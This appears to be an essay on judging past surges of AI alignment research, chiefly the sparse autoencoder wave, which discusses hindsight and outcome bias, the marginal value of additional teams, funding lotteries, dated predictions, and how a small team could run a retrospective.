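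One study of hindsight is closer to the present problem because it tested judgments about the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants. The effect was 0.40 standard deviations.

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For a surge, this means reading what people wrote when it began, because their memories are less reliable. In one study Fischhoff describes, people who had made predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

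After the DeepMind team changed course, one critic called the outcome entirely foreseeable. This critic had better support than most, having left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety because of such doubts. That shows foresight about interpretability in general, though leaving a topic off a list isn't an estimate of how likely it is to fail. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that nobody may be able to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. Anyone could have made that argument in 2023, so it is evidence about the decision. But Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that the argument will seem more important now than it would have then.

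### Blaming people for bad luck

Hindsight bias distorts an evaluator's estimate of the odds. Outcome bias can remain even when the evaluator knows the odds exactly, and Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to isolate it. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

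Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well.

The students saw both versions of each case, and many repeated the answer they remembered giving earlier, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants thought the outcome should count, but the effect also appeared among the 44 who thought it should not.

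Professional experience doesn't remove the bias. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked diagnostic decisions out of 10, with 5 or less meaning insufficient performance. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments applies directly to neglected research directions. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and would learn the result of the gamble either way. When he took the $200, participants still judged him partly by how the gamble would have turned out. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

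If Cammarata turns out to be right that individual neurons are readable, people will probably think worse of the choice to train SAEs, although nobody had his evidence in 2023. His findings belong in an estimate of the surge's opportunity cost, because that is a judgment of the outcome, but they are much less useful for judging whether choosing SAEs was a bad decision.

### What a negative result is worth

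A negative result is valuable when it frees people to do something better, so an evaluator can start by counting the researcher-years it frees. The count should exclude anyone who was working on the research direction only because of the surge, since they would have been free without it.

In the earlier comparison, a surge of 60 people settled a question two and a half years sooner than 15 people would have, but used 30 more researcher-years. If the early answer also kept 20 other people from spending those two and a half years building on the method, it would free 50 researcher-years, and the surge would save 20 researcher-years overall.

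When a negative result frees researchers to change direction, the gain is only the difference between what they do next and what they would have done otherwise. If each person produces 0.2 results a year in the new direction and would have produced 0.05 in the old one, 50 freed researcher-years yield a gain of 7.5 results. If there is a 10% chance that the negative result is wrong and the old direction would have yielded 0.5 results per person a year, the expected gain falls to about 5.3.

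People also have to believe a negative result before they act on it. Nobody has counted how many people changed direction because of the negative results on SAEs, or worked out how long they would otherwise have kept working on them.

### The first team and the fiftieth

So far we have treated the surge as one decision, but it consisted of many, and some may have been much better than others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a direction can work at all. If it can, each team has a 30% chance of making it work, whatever the other teams do, and success is worth 100 results. A team that works on something else produces 1 result. An extra team makes a difference only if the direction can work and every earlier team has failed, so the nth team adds

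0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 100 = 6 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

results on average.

| Teams | Expected results | Results given up elsewhere | Net gain | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 17.6 | 6 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20 | 0.0 | Less than 0.01 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 50 | −30.0 | Almost nothing |

The first team is an excellent bet, the sixth is barely worthwhile, and the fiftieth is a waste. A surge of 20 teams breaks even, so an evaluator who judged it as a whole might see nothing wrong, although 14 of the teams would have done more good elsewhere. If each team's chance were 10% instead of 30%, the best number of teams would still be only seven.

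The first six teams were a good bet and the fiftieth was a bad one, whether or not the research direction succeeds. A critic who cites its failure or a supporter who cites its success would be using the wrong evidence to judge the fiftieth team.

The example assumes that all the teams are doing the same thing. A fiftieth team that tested the method on a new kind of problem, or built software for the others, could be worth far more. Late teams also had more information. A team that took up SAEs in October 2023 had promising early results and few competitors. By the end of 2024, researchers knew that different teams could get different dictionaries from the same model, and SAEs still had no clear practical success. Joining then was a weaker bet because there was more competition and the evidence was less encouraging.

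Whether anyone deserves blame for the late teams is a separate question. A new researcher may not have known how many others were joining, and may have chosen sensibly for their own training or career. Funders and fellowship organisers could more easily see how many people were joining. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says that interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Even if Nanda is right, the first few researchers may have chosen well.

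### The date of judgement

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. An evaluator looking in 1890 for later work that relied on them would have found almost nothing. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the DeepMind team's essay by comparing interpretability with glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice. Some of the benefits of glass also came very late, since people had been wearing spectacles for about three centuries before anyone combined lenses into a telescope.

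Such cases favour patience, but alignment research may have a deadline, the arrival of dangerous AI systems. Suppose one direction will yield 10 results after twenty years and another will yield 2 after two years, and results are worthless once the deadline has passed. If the chance of reaching the deadline is h each year, the values are

slow direction = 10 × (1 − h)²⁰

fast direction = 2 × (1 − h)²

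With a 2% chance each year, the slow direction is worth 6.7 results and the fast one 1.9. With a 10% chance, the slow direction is worth 1.2 and the fast one 1.6. The two are equal at about 8.6%, so people who disagree only about when advanced AI will arrive can reach opposite verdicts. AI that speeds up research could also shorten the twenty years, which would help the slow direction.

An evaluator should judge the choice by the range of deadlines that seemed reasonable at the time. If AI has progressed faster than a careful person would have expected in 2023, a slow direction will have turned out worse than it looked, but that doesn't make it a bad choice.

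Richard Ngo thinks research should not be judged by its expected route to impact at all. He was the commenter who said that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of their theories, and he thinks asking for such a route steers people away from important science. He prefers research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and counts interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. Another defender of interpretability has pointed out that if only practical uses counted, Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops.

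However, we remember Newton and Darwin because their work succeeded, so using them to show that curiosity is a good guide is a form of outcome bias. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, and little came of it. To know whether curiosity-driven research is a good bet, we would need to count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. One participant in the discussion replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Another noted that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

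In reply, the DeepMind team accepts that nobody can predict every breakthrough, but says researchers still need feedback to tell a promising idea from a dead end while they are working on it. This feedback can come from experiments with no practical use. For example, a researcher who thinks they understand part of a model can predict what will happen when they change it, then check. The team lets people continue past its two-week check if they have new ideas, and accepts that some kinds of research need longer.

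This reply answers much of Ngo's objection, because Newton and Darwin also tested their ideas against observations long before those ideas had a practical use. But it doesn't show that people should prefer practical research. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that ambitious work has good feedback loops too, and that a fix nobody understands may suddenly stop working. If so, a complete understanding of models could still be a reasonable goal, as long as researchers check their progress.

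Ngo's objection is also a better defence of individuals following their curiosity than of many teams pursuing the same direction, since not knowing where the next breakthrough will come from is a poor reason to add a fiftieth team.

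## Why such retrospectives are rarely done, and what would make them possible

An evaluator can't separate bad luck from a bad decision without knowing what people expected when a surge began and what else they could have done. Alignment researchers look back on their own projects fairly often, but they seldom look back on a whole research direction and hardly ever compare it with the work it displaced.

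### The retrospectives that exist

The most regular retrospective is the Annual Review of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Each winter, members are asked to reconsider posts that are one to two years old, because by then early excitement has faded and flaws have had time to appear. A post needs two preliminary votes to enter a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Members then choose the most valuable posts by quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post uses more of a member's voting points than the last.

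This process compares posts with other posts. Ten excellent posts about SAEs could all do well without anyone asking whether so many people should have been working on SAEs, and a neglected direction that produced no posts can't receive votes.

Training programmes review themselves too. LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* lists reports from several, including MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The MATS report on summer 2023 came out that December, too soon to see what most fellows would go on to do. The title of another report, on a 2022 alignment course, gives a rise from 5% to 37% in the share of participants working on AI safety. This figure compares participants with their own past, and people who sign up for such a course may already be on their way into the field. Measuring what the course added would require following similar people who didn't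 take it.

Some researchers have come closer to weighing alternatives when judging their own work. The DeepMind team compared SAEs with simpler methods, and Christiano compared RLHF with supervised learning.

An outsider's review of grants is rarer. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews 23 grants worth $803,650 from a fund that supports work on AI risk and other long-term dangers. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched the web for each one and compared what he found with what he thought the fund could have expected. Eleven grants had done as well as expected or better, and six had done worse. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The share that met expectations was between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six turned out. He followed up on some of the grants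 and learned that a few quiet grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

A grant can beat expectations and still be worse than one the fund turned down. Sempere considers the alternative only once, when discussing a $39,000 grant for videos about alignment. Average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but the presenter also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so Sempere gives the fund less than full credit. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review. A manager of the fund has since agreed that it should publish more such reviews, but said it had commissioned some and been unhappy with the results.

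### Recording a baseline at the start

Before a surge, people usually don't write down what they expect to happen with it or without it. Funders have shown that recording predictions takes little time. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes a form where staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, could enter a probability, an outcome and a date when they recommended a grant. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, most of them in seconds or minutes. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 743 as true or false.

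The funder measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The staff scored 0.217, which is only a little better than that. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, which Prieto acknowledges could bias the results.

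These forecasts also assume that the funder makes the grant, so they do not show whether the grantee would have reached the same milestones without it. The forecasting company FutureSearch addressed this in mid-2026 by forecasting what a number of AI safety projects would achieve by the end of 2028 at several levels of funding, including none. If a project has a 30% chance of success with a grant and a 25% chance without it, the grant adds only five percentage points. FutureSearch notes that one programme of AI residencies would produce results even with no new grant, because other money had already paid for the 2026 group.

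Forecasts that anyone can check often cover only a narrow outcome. Many of FutureSearch's questions are about whether a government or AI company will cite a project by name in an official document. FutureSearch believes that companies already use one grantee's tools privately, but companies rarely name such tools in public, so the project could be useful and still not be cited.

At the start of a surge, a funder or fellowship could record dated predictions, a stop condition and a list of the proposals it turned down. The predictions should cover the favoured direction and at least one rival, with and without the extra money. The stop condition is a result that would end further large investment. The rejected proposals would give a later evaluator candidates for neglected directions, chosen before anyone knew which would succeed. The Long-Term Future Fund has published examples of proposals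 it narrowly rejected, but it fictionalised them to protect applicants, so nobody can follow them up. A confidential list with real names would solve this, if applicants agreed to it.

The last record is where entrants came from, which takes one question on the application form asking what applicants will do if they are turned down. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the grant, but even a biased answer is better than a guess years later. Asking why they chose the direction would also help. A commenter under *What just happened?* thinks many junior researchers copied one organisation's work on AI control (which aims to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy) without understanding the organisation's reasons. The commenter partly blames small grants and training programmes that had people running experiments by the third day.

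A stop condition carries the most risk. Suppose a funder agrees to stop unless SAEs beat the best simpler method on at least one of five safety tasks within a year. If a useless direction has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck and a promising one has a 30% chance, the rule will stop 77% of useless directions but also 17% of promising ones. A funder could lower this risk by responding to failure with an outside review before paying for more work, instead of stopping automatically.

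### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a critic of how researchers were testing SAEs, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, with a probability for each. The paper appeared later that month, and he scored the predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

Three of the ten had happened. Casper had given a 99% chance that people would look at the texts that activate dictionary items and judge whether they made sense, 95% to changes in behaviour that the SAE happened to make easy, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. The other seven were harder, and he had given none of them more than 25%. One was finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could.

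Casper's rule gives the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and takes away p points for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability Casper assigned to that thing. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points. The probabilities of the other seven add up to 1, so the paper lost 1 point and finished with −0.74. This is because Casper expected 3.74 of the ten things on average, and the paper did 3.

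The forecasts were very accurate, with a Brier score between 0.02 and 0.03, which makes the paper's disappointing score less informative than it looks. If the seven harder items were independent, Casper's own odds implied about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. A shortfall of 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

Whether the score is negative also depends on one judgement call. A commenter asked whether the paper's steering experiments already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they counted as a demonstration, but that nobody had started from a fixed list of changes and compared SAEs with other ways of making them. If another judge had accepted the harmful-behaviour item, the paper would have scored +0.26. Predictions like this are easier to score fairly if they name the method to beat and the test to use, and if someone other than the forecaster scores them.

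A single paper is also a poor unit to judge, because a team that got a good result on one of these tasks might publish it separately. Manifold's prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* allowed a year and did not require the work to be in that paper. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. A year is a fairer period, but the question would have resolved the same way whether researchers had managed three of the ten or seven.

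Neither the list nor the market could show that the SAE team should have worked on something else, and Casper said he didn't think SAE research was misguided. To give a later evaluator a baseline, he could have added a second set of probabilities for a team of the same size using linear probes on the same practical tasks, which would probably have taken him another hour.

### Judges with something to lose

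The people best able to judge a surge usually took part in it. The field has perhaps 600 to 1,200 technical researchers, so the others are likely to know the participants or compete with them for money. Sempere left out five grants, which made up almost a fifth of the money in the two rounds, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

A small panel can reduce this problem. A participant in the surge can explain what happened, while someone from a neglected research direction and someone from outside alignment make the ratings. Outsiders take longer to learn the subject and will miss things that a participant would notice. Excluding participants altogether would be worse, since only they know many of the important facts.

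Another difficulty is that publishing a retrospective can hurt the people it assesses. Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but kept that version private, apart from two examples. He thought being publicly rated a failure might distress people who had taken a sensible risk, and that errors in his assessments could harm them. Some of the fund's managers told him they had found the private version useful. The public version protects the grantees, but readers can't check most of the ratings. A review of a research direction can avoid some of this by publishing evidence about methods but only totals for people.

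Funders and companies need less protection, but they also have little to gain from bad news. A funder risks losing donors if it finds it wasted money, so it may prefer not to look. It could remove that temptation by setting aside money for a review when it opens a grant call and promising to publish whatever the reviewers find. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. One per cent of that would be $1.5 million, enough to pay for several reviews a year, though that money would no longer be available for research.

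### Ngo's charge, and the replies

Richard Ngo gives a less innocent explanation for the lack of retrospectives in *What just happened?*. He argues that people in alignment often used counterfactual reasoning to excuse what they already wanted to do. The past could have gone many ways without a given project, so someone who wants to believe in the project can nearly always find a version that turns out worse. Ngo thinks this happened most inside AI companies, where the work also brought money, prestige and closeness to power.

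One of Ngo's examples is the argument from overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could make AI advance suddenly once somebody uses them. Some researchers said that faster progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress slower and safer. The argument holds only if something else limits progress later. Ngo complains that people defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that some other limit would remain, until hardly any were left. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who disagrees with much of the essay, agrees that these arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

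Ngo also says that people, himself included, kept quiet about such errors because they were afraid to criticise the powerful and felt obliged to assume good faith. When he reread an old post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. This is good evidence that he was afraid. But he infers from other researchers' actions that their arguments were insincere, and people can make the same mistakes honestly.

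Jan, a commenter from a research group in Prague, replied that the incentives are harder to resist than Ngo allows, because nobody gets credit for steps they didn't take. In early 2023 the group had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them a place to write out their reasoning. It decided not to publish these ideas, and for the next two years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo answered that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run. Marks thinks retrospectives are similarly biased towards action, because the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of holding back.

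Another commenter suggested, as a partial remedy, that a researcher could publish a hash of an idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets the researcher prove later that the text existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. Someone who had considered this objected that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for work you have decided not to do. Hashes seem better suited to private predictions and stop conditions, which are short.

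A deeper reply to Ngo is that there may have been no better path. On this view, capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and anyone who convinced the world that AGI mattered was bound to inspire some people to race for it. If so, a bad result doesn't show that anyone chose badly. But this reply is also a counterfactual claim. Its defenders need to explain which other paths they considered and why those would have failed, just as critics need to name one that would have worked. The reply also doesn't answer Ngo's charge of dishonest reasoning, which could be true even if there was no better option.

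Ngo asks researchers to state the beliefs on which a decision depends, and later either admit that a belief proved false or say publicly that they have changed their reasons. He doesn't want a central body to pass judgement, because he trusts no institution to do it, and he prefers statements by individuals because groups make it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. Researchers who go first take a risk, since people who state their reasons are easier to criticise than people who say nothing. Ngo finds Christiano's writing about RLHF defensive but gives him some credit for doing it at all, and says that almost none of the field's other influential figures have written anything similar.

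A simple rule would catch some of the excuses. If someone discounts the harm their work did because others would have done it anyway, they must discount the benefit by the same percentage. Suppose a project did 10 units of good and 6 of harm, and there was an 80% chance that somebody else would have done the same work. Discounting both by 80% gives a net contribution of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If the team discounts only the harm, it can claim 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, which is eleven times as much.

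### Secrecy, shifting goals and late verdicts

When companies use research privately, outsiders can't see its successes or its failures. Marks says he publishes less than he used to because some of the work applies known methods to problems specific to Anthropic's systems, some would reveal how the company trains its models, and some makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about competitors. These reasons apply whether or not the work succeeded, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that unpublished work failed.

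An outside evaluator could interview staff confidentially and publish only totals, such as how many companies would lose more than a month of work if a method disappeared. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, and a company could still choose which employees the evaluator interviews.

Goals also change during the work. A team that sets out to understand a whole model may end up with a useful monitor. Suppose it starts with five aims, achieves one, drops the other four and adds two that it has already achieved. It has met one of its five original aims, but all three on the final list. Scoring against the original list leaves out useful surprises, while scoring against the final one makes almost any project look successful, because people tend to drop the aims they are failing to reach. The team should keep the original list and record the date and reason for each change, so that the evaluator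 can report both scores. This takes little time, but it may tempt people to write aims so vague that they never need changing.

By the time a retrospective is finished, the field may have moved on to other tools and the people involved may have new jobs. An early review can still influence what people do next, but it will miss benefits that are slow to appear. A funder could plan two reviews, perhaps after eighteen months and four years, and ask for the interviews at the first, while people still remember what they turned down. The second review costs extra and may come too late to change any decision about that research direction, but it shows how far the first could be trusted.

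Even perfect records of the SAE surge would describe only one surge, and waiting for enough surges to compare statistically would take decades. Studying the many grants and people within a surge is more practical, and a funder can make those much easier to compare by leaving some of its choices to chance.

### What a funding lottery can measure

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and then choose winners at random from the rest. The winners and losers of the draw should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the losers show what the winners would have done without the money.

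Without a lottery, researchers usually compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a weakness of this method. People whose first application failed seemed to do better, as measured by citations, when they applied again than people who had won the first time. The likely reason is that those whose research went badly after a rejection didn't apply again and so were missing from the comparison. People can still drop out after a lottery, but the funder has a complete list of the losers from the day of the draw and can try to follow all of them.

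For a surge, the most useful thing to follow is what people work on. Suppose 60 proposals for SAE research pass review and a funder draws 30 of them. A year later, the applicants are working on the following:

| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 27 | 12 |
| Other alignment problems | 2 | 10 |
| Something outside alignment | 1 | 8 |

Twelve of the 30 applicants who did not get grants took up SAEs anyway, so the grants brought in about 15 people rather than 27. Eight of those 15, just over half, would otherwise have worked on other alignment problems. No other method in the field measures this displacement so directly.

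Lotteries have been less successful at measuring productivity. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013, and HERC, a research centre at Oxford, helped to compare the winners with the losers. The study followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). Funding might therefore have reduced the number of papers by a third or raised it by nearly 40%. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many researchers, or 350, which is roughly 30% to 60% of the technical AI safety field.

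A grant's effect on choice of direction should be easier to detect because it may be so large. In the invented lottery, the 95% interval for the number of people drawn into SAEs is about 9 to 21 out of 30. Displacement is less certain, with an interval of about 2 to 14 people, so a funder would want to combine several rounds.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, runs a much larger lottery. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold, according to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The academy's awards for 2025–26 went to 244 of more than 1,200 applicants. If 60% passed that year too, the draw left nearly 500 unsuccessful applicants to compare with the winners. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because its grants last up to two years and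 a three-year trial was too short to judge the research.

Applications rose by about 70% after the lottery began. That may be good for fairness, since the academy also reports a more diverse group of applicants, but reviewers have to check every application against the threshold. A funder also gives up whatever skill its reviewers have at ranking the proposals that pass. Little is lost if those proposals are nearly equal, so a cautious funder could choose the best ones as usual and draw lots only among those near the cut-off. The results would then apply only to applicants near the cut-off, and not to the best applicants, whom it funded outright.

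Applicants who lose a funding lottery may find money elsewhere, which makes the grant look less important than it was. They can also use the tools that the surge produces, just as the winners can, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of a grant and not of the surge as a whole. To learn more about the choice of research direction, a funder could enter proposals of similar quality on SAEs, probes and other problems in one lottery, and later compare what the winners in each direction found.

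### A retrospective that a small team could finish

Lotteries and dated predictions can help only with future surges. For one that has already happened, such as the SAE surge, a team of three could do useful work in about two months. The team should include one member who took part in the surge, one from a neglected direction, and one from outside alignment. The times below are rough guesses.

| Step | Person-weeks |
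|---|---|
| Publish the question, the baselines and the definition of a decisive result | 2 |
| Collect proposals, forecasts and criticism written before the outcome was known | 3 |
| Find out where 60 entrants came from and what they would have done instead | 6 |
| Apply the removal test to ten later tools | 6 |
| Estimate what two neglected directions would have produced | 4 |
| Send out a draft, collect replies and publish the data | 5 |

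The work would take 26 person-weeks in total, or half a researcher-year. That is less than 1% of the 70 to 140 researcher-years that may have gone into the first 17 months of the SAE surge. At the $3,850 a week that Anthropic pays its fellows, salaries would come to about $100,000.

Publishing the plan first stops the team from later choosing the baseline that gives the answer it prefers. The team can then pick 60 people at random from everyone who wrote papers in the research direction, look up their earlier work, and ask them for old applications and emails that show what other offers and plans they had. If half of the 60 would otherwise have worked on other alignment problems, the share among everyone who wrote papers in the direction is probably between 37% and 63%.

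The survey alone would narrow the rough estimate of displacement only from 12–75 researcher-years annually to about 19–63. To narrow it much further, the team would also need to count the people properly. If the author list showed about 75 full-time people, the survey and the count together would give a range of 28–47.

After outsiders choose the ten tools for the removal test, two team members can interview the builders and separately estimate how much extra work each tool would have needed. The team should include large disagreements between the two estimators in the published data, because they show which estimates depend on who makes them.

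The neglected directions are the hardest part. Four person-weeks is enough to find two candidates in research agendas from before the surge, compare them with similar directions that did gain people, and interview roughly eight experts, but not to discover work that nobody proposed. The team should give a range for each direction and a separate answer for each baseline, and let participants publish their objections beside the findings.

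Such a study would be worth doing if it changed what people did next time. Suppose the next surge will use 60 researcher-years, and better planning could save six of them. A retrospective that takes half a researcher-year would, on average, save more time than it uses if it has more than a one-in-twelve chance of producing that saving.
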